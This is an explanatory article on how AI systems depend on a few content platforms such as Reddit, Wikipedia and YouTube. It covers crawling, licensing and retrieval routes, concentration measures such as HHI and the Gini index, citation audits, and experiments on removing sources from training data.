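# Concentration of AI information supply in a few content platforms

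## How text on content platforms reaches AI systems

Concentration of AI information supply means that many AI systems rely on text from a small number of websites. Most of these sites are user-generated platforms, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where users rather than staff write the content. Developers train chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on text from these platforms, and the chatbots also look up pages on them while answering. Some platforms now charge AI companies for access and try to block those that do not pay. As a result, courts and competition scholars now examine how AI companies use this text.

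### Training and retrieval

Underneath a chatbot lies a large language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word) given the words before it. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2, express the probability of a whole text x, made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ, as a product of such steps:

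p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over a very large amount of text, so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the words that came next in that text. A model trained on thousands of posts about dishwashers gets better at continuing sentences about dishwashers, and so picks up some of what the posts assert. Each post changes many of the numbers very slightly, and millions of other texts change the same numbers, so the finished model holds no record of which page a fact came from.

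Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system fetches pages and gives their text to the model with the question, and the model uses that text to compose an answer. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to a search provider, and may send narrower queries after looking at the results. Because the software has the address of each page it fetched, it can put a link beside each sentence that relies on that page. A model working from training alone may also produce something that looks like a source, but it generates the address like any other text, so the page may not exist. Dependable citations therefore come only from retrieval, and a platform can influence thousands of answers through training without being cited in any of them.

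### The main platforms and their owners

The listed company Reddit Inc. runs Reddit, a discussion forum divided into topic communities called subreddits. Volunteers write the online encyclopedia Wikipedia, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation hosts it. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, is the largest site in the Stack Exchange network. In 2021 the investment group Prosus bought the company that runs it. Several other platforms belong to firms that build AI. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) lists YouTube under Google, LinkedIn and the code repository GitHub under Microsoft, Facebook and Instagram under Meta, and X (formerly Twitter) under Elon Musk's xAI.

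On all of these sites, the person who writes a post generally keeps the copyright and grants the platform a licence through its terms of use. Contributors to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow also license their text to everybody under Creative Commons terms, which allow reuse, including commercial reuse, if the reuser gives credit and applies the same conditions. Reddit's users grant a broad licence to the company. Reddit's own copyrights cover only the tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself, out of billions on the site, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC*. For the rest, it relies on the rights that users gave it. Those rights are enough to sell access, but the money seldom reaches the people who wrote the text. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major data deals and found that only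 seven paid the original creators.

### Four routes for one post

Suppose a Reddit user posts that a dishwasher that hums but does not fill often has a stuck float switch, and that a light tap with a spoon handle will free it. This tip is invented to illustrate the real routes by which a post could end up in an AI answer.

One way text reaches AI systems is through a crawl for training data. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Crawling is a form of scraping, which means collecting web pages automatically without using a channel that the site provides for it. A developer can run its own crawler, as OpenAI does with GPTBot and Anthropic does with ClaudeBot, or take pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that anyone may download. The developer then extracts the text, removes duplicates, filters for quality and trains a model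 on what remains. If a tip posted on Reddit passes the filters, a model released months later may repeat it without mentioning Reddit.

Reddit can object to crawling in its robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator states which crawlers may fetch which pages. The file works only on companies that choose to obey it. Anthropic commits to obeying it in its *Model training notice*, which adds that its crawler, ClaudeBot, doesn't open password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that separate people from programs. Operators who distrust such commitments can require logins and CAPTCHAs for all visitors. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*, a block on ClaudeBot signals that Anthropic should leave the site's future material out of its training data. The block is therefore of little help once a crawler has saved a post.

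Until now a site has had to write separate rules for each developer's crawler. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, that it would honour a common robots.txt signal against training and aimed to implement it in the coming months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply the signal to retrieving pages for Gemini's answers. But the site's operator sets the signal. Someone who posts a tip on the site can delete it before a crawler arrives, but has few other ways to keep it out of a corpus.

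The tip can also reach an AI system through a licensed feed. Reddit offers an API, through which software can request the platform's data in structured form and under the platform's terms. Google and OpenAI have both signed data licences with Reddit, which are contracts that let an AI developer use a platform's content, usually for a fee. Radsch describes the feed as a regular supply of fresh, real-time data. A licensee might therefore receive the tip soon after its author posts it, without having to clean up a web page. Whether the answer cites Reddit depends on how the licensee uses the data, since a licence may cover training, retrieval, display or a mix of these.

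Reddit has the most control over this route because it can refuse a buyer or end a contract. Users also benefit, according to Reddit, because its agreements let it enforce their right to delete what they wrote (Fortune, 2025). A licensee can easily remove a deleted post from a database, but removing its influence from a model that has already trained on it is much harder.

Text also reaches AI systems through search engines. A search engine keeps an index, a stored catalogue of pages arranged so that it can quickly find those that match a query. Once the tip's page is in the index, a chatbot asked about a humming dishwasher may run a search that returns the Reddit thread, and its answer can link to the thread. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* describes the product as using both third-party search providers and content that partners supply directly. ChatGPT may send queries from business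 and university customers to Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*.

Reddit could keep the thread out of search indexes by blocking the engines' crawlers, but it would lose the human visitors who arrive through search. According to its crawler documentation, OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training text and OAI-SearchBot to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and a site can block either one alone. Reddit could therefore refuse training and still be cited in those answers. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages when a user's request calls for it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to those visits because a user initiates them. The search company can also stop the thread from reaching an AI developer through search by declining to supply its results.

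In the remaining case, a company scrapes a search engine's results and resells them. Reddit is suing one such company, SerpApi, along with Perplexity, an AI answer engine that allegedly used its tool. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of the complaint, SerpApi imitates human visitors to get past SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping programs off its results pages, and Perplexity then extracts snippets of Reddit posts and puts them in a database from which it builds answers. The scraper can collect the dishwasher tip from Google's page without ever contacting Reddit's servers, so no setting on Reddit's site will stop it. Google can try to detect the scraper, and Reddit can press Google to do so under their agreement or go to court. If the tip's author deletes it, the resold copy may remain. The court gave this problem particular attention when it found that Reddit had adequately alleged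 harm to its reputation.

Perplexity may not be unusual in this. Peec AI's *ChatGPT search result providers*, a vendor's study from September 2026, traced ChatGPT's results to OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside suppliers, some of which scrape Google. The study relied partly on labels in the data that ChatGPT's servers send out, and it identifies one supplier only as "very likely" the scraping firm Bright Data. OpenAI pays Reddit for content and, if the study is right, may also receive snippets of Reddit threads through scraped Google pages. The user sees the same link in either case. Counting citations therefore shows how often Reddit appears, but not which route the text took or whether anyone paid for it.

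### From Reddit votes to standard corpora

AI developers turned to these platforms because users had already sorted the content. Most researchers at the time trained language models on a single kind of writing, such as news articles, Wikipedia or fiction, but Radford and colleagues wanted a large and varied collection of text for GPT-2. Common Crawl was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and checking the whole web by hand would have cost too much. Instead, they collected every outgoing link on Reddit that had earned at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny".

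The WebText corpus began with 45 million links shared on Reddit. Removing duplicates and cleaning the text left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. The corpus contained the pages that Reddit users linked to, so a manufacturer's manual linked from a popular post would have qualified, but a repair tip written in a comment would not. At this stage, Reddit users influenced the corpus more by selecting text than by writing it. WebText excluded all Wikipedia pages because so many other datasets already used Wikipedia that overlap between training and test material could muddle the results.

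Later corpora included the platforms' own text. In 2020, the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, a public training corpus that included Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a new collection of pages linked from Reddit. Meta listed Wikipedia and Stack Exchange among the training sources for its first LLaMA model in 2023. By then, developers routinely used both and still disclosed this in their publications.

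### What developers no longer publish

OpenAI never released WebText, but it published a list of the thousand web domains that contributed most to it. Most leading developers now offer nothing comparable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may come from the new questions and companies in the 2025 index. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM's score of 95 is evidence that disclosure is possible.

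Legislators have tried to reverse the trend. California has required a high-level summary of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI responded with broad categories such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets, and argues that copyright litigation gives developers a reason to stay vague. The European Union's AI Act requires more. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the duty to publish a summary began in August 2025, with enforcement a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the official template calls for a list of the top 10 percent of domains the developer scraped, with a lighter requirement for small firms.

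The companies' filings fall well short of that. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and in the space for domain names it describes types of sites, among them "community and general-interest sites". The equivalent entry in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is worded almost identically, although xAI acknowledges training on social media posts and says that X users can opt out. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the quality assessment's three authors work, had found 39 summaries when it published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None of them identified the specific websites the developer crawls. Most developers that mentioned Common Crawl did not say which edition they used, so nobody can check the archive for a particular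 page. By early December the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. Small open developers such as Pleias earned top grades for transparency, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly received a C or C+.

Outsiders therefore cannot work out what fraction of a leading model's training text came from Reddit or Wikipedia, whether a licence supplied anything that a crawl had not already collected, or how much two rival models learned from the same threads. Researchers can test whether a model reproduces a known passage word for word, but this misses whatever the model learned without memorising. If a chatbot recommends the spoon handle without a link, the advice might have come from the Reddit post, a copy on another site or a repair manual. Most studies of concentration measure retrieval because citations are visible.

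## How concentrated AI's sources are

Concentration is how unevenly AI systems' citations or training text are spread across sites. It differs from dependence, which is how much worse a system becomes when it loses a source and has to use substitutes. A site may receive a tenth of all citations and still be easy to replace, while a rarely cited site may be the only source for a particular fact. Measuring concentration is therefore only a first step, and the results vary a great deal with the method of counting.

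### The measures

Citation share is the most direct measure. If a sample of AI answers contains N citations and cᵢ of them point to site i, that site's citation share is

sᵢ = cᵢ / N

Answer share counts answers instead of links. If the sample has A answers and Aᵢ of them cite site i at least once, then

aᵢ = Aᵢ / A

Suppose an engine gives 100 answers with 10 citations each, and 40 of those answers cite Reddit once. Reddit's answer share is 40 / 100 = 40%, but its citation share is 40 / 1,000 = 4%. This gap tends to widen as an engine puts more links in each answer.

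Analysts can also divide by only some of the citations. If social sites receive 50 of the 1,000 citations, Reddit's 40 make up 80% of social citations. If the ten most-cited sites together receive 160, Reddit accounts for 25% of their citations. The same 100 answers can therefore produce a figure for Reddit of 4%, 25%, 40% or 80%, each correct for its own denominator. This is one reason published figures for Reddit range from below 1% to above 40%.

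Other measures cover the whole distribution. The share of the top k sites is the sum of the k largest citation shares:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all n sites' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Because the HHI squares each site's share, large sites dominate the result. A site with 30% of citations adds 0.09, while a site with 3% adds 0.0009. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally cited sites that would produce the same value, so an HHI of 0.1 corresponds to ten equally cited sites. If shares are expressed in percent, the maximum is 10,000 points instead of 1. On that scale, Reddit's 4% share in the example adds 16 points, although Reddit appears in two of every five answers.

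The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequal the sites are. With the sites in order from least cited (i = 1) to most cited (i = n), it is

G = [(2×1 − n − 1)c₁ + (2×2 − n − 1)c₂ + … + (2n − n − 1)cₙ] / (n × N)

The Gini index is 0 when all the sites receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of them. It can rank two sets of sources in the opposite order from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the sites' squared shares. If two sites each receive half the citations, the Gini index is 0 and the HHI is 0.5. If ten sites receive 9% each and another 90 share the remaining 10% equally, the Gini index is 0.8 but the HHI is only about 0.08. A long list of sites that an engine cites once or twice raises the Gini index but barely affects the HHI. The HHI and the largest single share are therefore more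 useful for judging how far one source could influence an engine's answers.

### What the academic audits found

The largest multilingual audit, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026), analysed 131,514 citations from answers about 66 brands in 12 languages, collected in 2026 from Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI systems. About 18% of the cited domains (3,863 of 21,033) received 80% of the citations. Wikipedia was the most cited domain in 11 of the 12 languages, with shares from 3.7% in Polish to 5.7% in Finnish. In Lithuanian, the most cited domain was vz.lt, a business newspaper. Reddit received 619 citations, or about 0.5%. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, a company that develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

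Whether this counts as concentrated depends on the measure. Because 18% of domains hold 80% of citations, the Gini index must be above 0.6, which is high. But Wikipedia's overall share was only 4.4%. The ten leading domains add about 27 points to the HHI. Every other domain had 0.45% or less, so the rest can add at most about 40, which puts the HHI below 70 out of 10,000. AI systems used some sites far more than others in this sample, but no single site supplied a large part of the total.

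In 23,027 cases, the link recorded in the audit led to a Google redirect address instead of the cited page, so Żatuchin replaced the address with the site name stored in the citation's title. Without that correction, a Google address would have appeared to receive 17.5% of all citations, about four times as many as Wikipedia. Perplexity supplied more than two thirds of the citations, so the pooled figures mostly reflect Perplexity.

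Differences between engines are clearer in China. For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), Zhen, Liu and colleagues put 614 questions three times each to the web and app versions of Doubao (ByteDance), DeepSeek, Yuanbao (Tencent) and Qwen (Alibaba). They work for a company that monitors AI search, and they used its tool to collect 160,860 citations. The Doubao app relied most on leading sites. One domain received 28.6% of its citations, and its HHI was 0.094, equivalent to about 11 equally cited sites. That domain accounts for nearly nine tenths of that HHI (0.286² ≈ 0.082). Zhen and colleagues link the result to the ecosystem around Douyin, ByteDance's video platform. DeepSeek's leading domain received about 5% of its citations, and its HHI was about 0.01, equivalent to some 100 equally cited sites.

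On the 10,000-point scale, the Doubao app scores 940 and DeepSeek about 100. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points, about twice the Doubao app's score.

The comparison is only illustrative, because the agencies usually calculate the HHI from companies' sales in a market where customers could switch between products. A citation is not a sale, and many cited sites receive no payment. The 614 questions don't form a market either, since a page about applying for public housing can't replace a review of a projector. Web domains also don't correspond to companies. Google, for example, owns both google.com and YouTube, so counting by owner would give a higher HHI than counting by domain.

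An average over many subjects can also hide concentration on a few questions. Zhen and colleagues found that the top domain received less than 30% of the citations for about 95% of the questions, and at least half for only 0.8%. Citations tended to be more concentrated for questions with a definite answer, such as a manufacturer's official telephone number, where relying on one site may be reasonable. Answers to requests for recommendations cited a wider range of sites.

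A citation is also weak evidence of how much an engine used the page. Zhen and colleagues had a language model rate each citation, and it classed 55% as nominal, meaning the source was listed but contributed little identifiable content to the answer. They had no human ratings to check this against, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

Traditional search results can be concentrated too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares them with AI answers. The study covered 55,936 queries, sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot, and to ordinary Google and Bing search. The queries came from terms trending on Google and X between 16 July and 10 August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and an existing set of controversial questions. All six AI engines had a lower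 Gini index than the two search engines, meaning their sources were less concentrated, and 37% of all the domains appeared only in AI answers.

This evidence of greater diversity is weaker than it appears. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the queries 1,000 times to test the differences, only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both Google and Bing. ChatGPT differed significantly only from Google, and Perplexity, AI Mode and Copilot from neither. Gemini and Grok also cited the least, and 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's had no links. The researchers suspect that this partly explains the two systems' low scores.

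An engine can also draw on many sites overall while showing each user only a few. The AI answers cited 3.4 domains on average, compared with 7.3 on a page of search results. An answer that links once to each of three domains has an HHI of 0.33, however varied the engine's sources are across all its answers.

Two other audits also found that citations were unevenly distributed. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search platforms and found that the top 20 domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of citations, depending on the platform. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that a fairly small set of domains was cited repeatedly, while many others were rarely cited.

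### Commercial rankings and their denominators

Most published rankings come from companies that sell software or advice for getting brands into AI answers. These companies often use much larger samples than the academic audits do, but they tend to ask questions that interest their clients, and outsiders can rarely check the full list. The companies also benefit if brands think citations are valuable and hard to predict.

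Profound (2025), which sells a tracking platform, analysed 680 million citations from August 2024 to June 2025. It reported each site's share of all an AI service's citations and its share of the citations to that service's ten most-cited sites. Reddit received 6.6% of all Perplexity's citations and 46.7% of those to its top ten. Wikipedia received 7.8% of all ChatGPT's citations and 47.9% of those to its top ten. Wikipedia's two figures differ so much because ChatGPT's top ten sites together received only about 16% of its citations.

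In June 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* reported figures from an earlier version of the study without saying that they were shares of citations to the top ten sources only. A reader would have concluded that nearly half of ChatGPT's citations went to Wikipedia, about six times the real figure. Profound's numbers imply an HHI of roughly 70 to 120 points across all ChatGPT citations, depending on how those outside the top ten are distributed.

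Ahrefs, which sells a tracker called Brand Radar, calculates each site's share as a percentage of the citations to the top sources in its ranking. For Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (June 2026)* (Ahrefs, 2026) puts YouTube at 20.9%, Reddit at 19.6%, Facebook at 11.6% and English Wikipedia at 4.8%. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) puts YouTube at 24.5%, based on more than 3 million US queries. YouTube kept its lead even though 11% fewer answers cited it than a month earlier, because most of the other leading sites lost more.

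Leaving out the smaller sites raises the HHI as well. The 50 shares in Ong's November ranking give an HHI of about 1,250, which looks fairly concentrated. But if those 50 sites received half of all citations, they would contribute only a quarter of that, about 310 points, to an HHI based on every citation. The ranking doesn't include the number of citations outside the top 50, so nobody can calculate the full index from it.

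Other Google and OpenAI products have different most-cited sites. Google's own domain is first with 23.4% in Ong's *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (2026), while Wikipedia is first with 10.1% in Ong's *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (2026). Both figures are again shares of citations to the top sites. Cornwell's *Who Decides What AI Cites?* (2026) reports that google.com had 4% of all AI Mode citations in July, largely from business profiles and product cards.

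Cornwell works for Tinuiti, a marketing agency that collects its figures through Profound's platform. Tinuiti generally reports shares of all citations, but it asks commercial questions, such as which moisturiser to buy. Search Engine Land's *AI citation data shows there is no universal top source for brands* (2026), also by Cornwell, gives Tinuiti's results for January 2026. Reddit received 24% of Perplexity's citations, more than 5% of ChatGPT's and 0.1% of Gemini's. Among social media citations alone, Reddit's share was 44% in AI Overviews and 5% in Gemini. Together, the two Gemini figures imply that social sites received only about 2% of Gemini's citations.

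Even within commercial questions, citation shares vary by subject. Reddit had 10% of citations for clothing and 2% for transport and logistics. Across all categories and engines, social sites received just over 9% of citations that month, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Emerges As Highly Cited Source In AI Engine Citations* (2026), and only Reddit and YouTube were consistently above 1%. In the fourth quarter of 2026, Tinuiti still found a wide range, with social sites receiving almost 14% of citations for clothing and 4% for over-the-counter health products.

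The share of answers that cite a platform is usually higher than the platform's share of all citations. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* reports that Reddit appeared in 5.5% of AI Overviews, according to Ahrefs, and received 2.3% of AI Overviews citations in September and October 2025, according to Profound. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is in the expected direction. According to DesignRush's *Reddit Marketing in 2026* (2026), nearly 60% of ChatGPT's responses cited Reddit in early August 2025, but only about 10% did by mid-September.

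The table sets some of these figures side by side.

| Reddit's share | Engine and period | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Gemini, January 2026 | All citations, commercial questions | Search Engine Land |
| 0.5% | Three AI systems, 2026 | All citations, questions about brands | Żatuchin |
| 1.8% | ChatGPT, August 2024 to June 2025 | All citations | Profound |
| 5.5% | AI Overviews, 2025 | Answers | Axios |
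| 6.6% | Perplexity, August 2024 to June 2025 | All citations | Profound |
| 19.6% | AI Overviews, June 2026 | Citations to the top sites | Ahrefs |
| 24% | Perplexity, January 2026 | All citations, commercial questions | Search Engine Land |
| 44% | AI Overviews, January 2026 | Citations to social sites | Search Engine Land |
| 46.7% | Perplexity, August 2024 to June 2025 | Citations to the top ten sites | Profound |
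| Nearly 60% | ChatGPT, early August 2025 | Answers | DesignRush |

Every figure above 40% in the table either is a percentage of answers, not citations, or leaves out most of the citations. The highest share of all citations is 24%. Shares also differ between AI products when the denominator is the same. In January 2026, Reddit's share of all citations was about 240 times as high on Perplexity as on Gemini in the same survey.

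A site's measured share also depends on which questions the trackers ask. For January and February 2026, Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* (2026) gives Reddit 12% of all ChatGPT citations in the United States, while Tinuiti, using commercial questions, found a share only somewhere above 5% in January. On professional topics, Profound found that AI chatbots cited LinkedIn more than any other domain, according to Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026). Two trackers also disagreed about which sites Perplexity cited most in June 2025. Profound ranked Reddit first, while Ahrefs put YouTube and Wikipedia well ahead and left Reddit outside the top ten. Calculating shares of the top ten sites' citations instead of all citations can't change the order of the sites, so the disagreement probably comes from the questions or the way the trackers collected the data.

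Averages over several engines can also mislead. Cornwell found that Amazon had 3% of citations on average across six engines in July 2026, but 14% on Copilot. Excluding Copilot lowered Amazon's share of citations for clothing from 3.7% to 0.5%.

Shares can change faster than the trackers publish them. Reddit's share on Perplexity had fallen to 2% by July 2026. In August, its share of ChatGPT's search citations dropped from 3.83% to 0.52%, according to Promptwatch data in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Rankings may hide such changes. When ChatGPT sharply cut its citations of Reddit and Wikipedia in September 2025, Semrush found that they were still its two most-cited domains. To be useful, a figure therefore needs to be given with its engine, date, denominator and a description of the questions.

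### Concentration in training data

With so little disclosure from today's developers, the evidence on training comes from older models and from datasets that anyone can inspect.

The main platforms supplied a modest part of the training text for Meta's first LLaMA model. Wikipedia accounted for 4.5% and Stack Exchange for 2%, according to Meta's 2023 paper. More than 80% came from two collections based on Common Crawl. Those collections drew on a very large number of sites and may have included more text from the same platforms, so the two percentages are minimums.

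Speech and video are far more concentrated. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), Longpre, Singh and colleagues traced the origins of nearly 4,000 public datasets, including 95 for speech and 104 for video. They report that YouTube supplied nearly a million hours of both speech and video, while the next most common sources supplied less than 100,000. The speech figure must be rounded up generously, since the audit's total for all speech datasets is 775,000 hours. Even so, YouTube provided several times as much as any other source. Before 2018, speech datasets relied mainly on telephone calls, audiobooks and recordings that researchers made with volunteers.

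A developer that trains on these public datasets therefore relies heavily on one company's platform, even if it downloads dozens of different datasets. The audit can't show how much the largest developers rely on YouTube, because they also use private collections and may license video from elsewhere.

Unlike the web crawls behind LLaMA, the text datasets in the audit are for post-training, a later stage in which a model learns from examples to follow instructions and answer questions. Longpre and colleagues found that encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than 1 trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in these datasets, or around half. English Wikipedia has only about five billion words, so the total must count many of the same articles many times. When many dataset makers reuse the same text, a small amount of original writing can make up a large share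 of the data.

Text written by AI models was growing fastest. It rose from less than 0.1% of the amount of encyclopedia text in these datasets in 2020 to 10% by 2024. Most of the models that dataset makers used to generate it came from OpenAI, so some developers had begun to rely on one AI company for training text as well as on the platforms.

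## Whether a leading source can be replaced

To measure how much an AI system depends on a source, researchers have to remove the source, let the system use whatever else is available, and check how much worse the system performs. Citation shares can't measure this, because how often a source is cited may not match how hard it is to replace.

### Dependence on one source and on a group

Let V(S) stand for the quality of the best AI system that a developer can build from a set of sources S, for example the percentage of test questions it answers correctly. Dependence on one source is then

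V(all sources) − V(all sources but one)

Statisticians call the comparison of a model's test scores with and without one source in its training data a leave-one-out measure. The result depends on the test as well as the source, since a model could lose everything it had learned about synthesisers and still get the same score on a history exam.

Suppose two repair forums cover mostly the same faults. A system with both forums scores 10, a system with only one scores 9, and a system with neither scores 0. Removing one forum lowers the score by only 1 because the other makes up for most of what is lost, but removing both lowers it by 10. Somebody who tested the forums one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters much and that losing both would lower the score by 2.

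The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit differently. It is the average amount a source adds across every order in which the sources could arrive. Whichever of forums A and B arrives first adds 9, and the other adds 1. Each forum's value is therefore (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the two values add up to the full 10.

A developer that loses one forum still loses only 1, but the loss is 10 if both forums close or start blocking crawlers. Tests that remove a single source can therefore understate how much a system relies on a group of sources, such as discussion forums. The difference affects how much a developer would pay to keep one forum or both. A related question arises in competition law, in the test of whether an input is indispensable.

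Shapley values account for overlap between sources, but computing them is rarely practical for large models. An exact calculation for 30 sources would require training a separate model on each of more than a billion combinations. Most experiments instead remove one source or one group of sources.

### What models lose when websites opt out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the removal of many sources at once, using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. They deleted the pages that sites' robots.txt files no longer allowed AI crawlers to fetch as of January 2025, which made up 8% of the text. The affected sites included The New York Times, WebMD and Stack Exchange. The researchers then trained one model on the full collection and another on what remained. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers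 that training adjusts) and trained on 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the deleted ones.

The model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 across ten standard tests, and the model trained without the blocked pages averaged 42.8. The second model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 and the first model scored 52.2. On the other nine tests, it averaged about 0.3 points lower than the first. Neither 0.3-point gap is large enough to mean much. A model trained without the blocked pages or 1,158 news sites averaged 42.6.

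Copies on other sites probably explain part of this. Before the deletions, 0.354% of the documents shared a 50-word passage with a New York Times article, and afterwards 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the newspaper's text. The remaining matches for Stack Exchange, by contrast, were mainly passages that its users had quoted from elsewhere, so the deletions probably removed more of the users' own writing.

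The model trained without the blocked pages did worse on more specialised tests of facts from tables and lists, and of false claims that test writers had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues also added blocked medical pages back in the last stage of training. In a run totalling 1.7 trillion tokens, this raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a test of public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In a run of only 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score fell by 0.4 points and the other rose by 0.6. The leading medical sites had supplied about 10 billion tokens of blocked text, compared with 1 billion from the leading news sites, so the amount of text may matter as well as the subject.

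The researchers also used another AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly and the model trained without the blocked pages answered 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 89.8%. The experiment's models were therefore too small to learn most of these facts from any source, and the results don't measure how much a leading model would lose without the blocked pages. After training on 1.7 trillion tokens of permitted text, the small model answered 30.2% correctly, and adding the blocked news pages at the end of training made no difference.

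Website blocks have since affected more text. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that by August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024. But the share of the wider FineWeb collection that a language model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. This is weak evidence that the blocks did no harm, because most began in mid-2023 or later and a general quality score can't detect missing facts. *Apertus* (2025), a project led by three of Fan's co-authors, retroactively applied a similar filter for website blocks to the web text for a larger open model. The filter removed more text in English than in other languages.

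Benchmarks can also leave out the facts that AI developers are most likely to lose access to. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of short factual questions, dropped those whose reference pages came from publishers that had opted out of AI use. This cut the set by 30.4%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The paper notes that the answers to niche questions may exist on very few websites. A developer that used only the shortened test could therefore lose access to those sites without seeing its model's score fall.

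### Sites, subjects and small sources

A developer who needs text about a subject, rather than text from a particular site, can often replace one site with another. Research on data mixing (choosing how much of each kind of text to train on) gives this some support. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that grouped training text by topic instead of by source. The resulting models performed better with the same mixing method and training budget.

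*LinMix* (2026) sorts 200 billion tokens of web text by subject, into 24 topics or into 288 combinations of topic and format, and uses small models to estimate how much each category contributes to a larger model's scores. The best mixes take as much of the most useful categories as the preset limits allow. Under this method, a repair thread counts the same whichever forum it comes from. Because the method adds up the categories' contributions, it doesn't capture overlap like that between the two forums. Neither work measures what happens when a particular site disappears.

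In languages with little text online, even a small source can have a large effect on a model's performance. For *PashtoCorp*, Rahman (2026) collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto, which has 60 million speakers, and retrained a small multilingual model after removing each group of sources in turn. Wikipedia supplied only 0.7% of the documents, but without it the model's score for recognising the names of people, places and organisations fell from about 20% to 10.3%. The score fell less, to 13.0%, without news radio sites, which supplied more than a third of the documents.

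The size of this effect is uncertain because each removal test ran once, the name test had only 100 training sentences, and the model with all the sources trained for 750 steps but the others for 400. The test also shares text with Wikipedia, which makes Wikipedia look more useful than it might be for other tasks. Still, the experiment illustrates that a source's share of a collection can be a poor guide to what a model would lose without it.

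### Openly licensed and synthetic text

Developers could also try to replace the unlicensed web. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse it. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The openly licensed text gave the best results on MMLU and ARC, two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but FineWeb did best on most of the other benchmarks.

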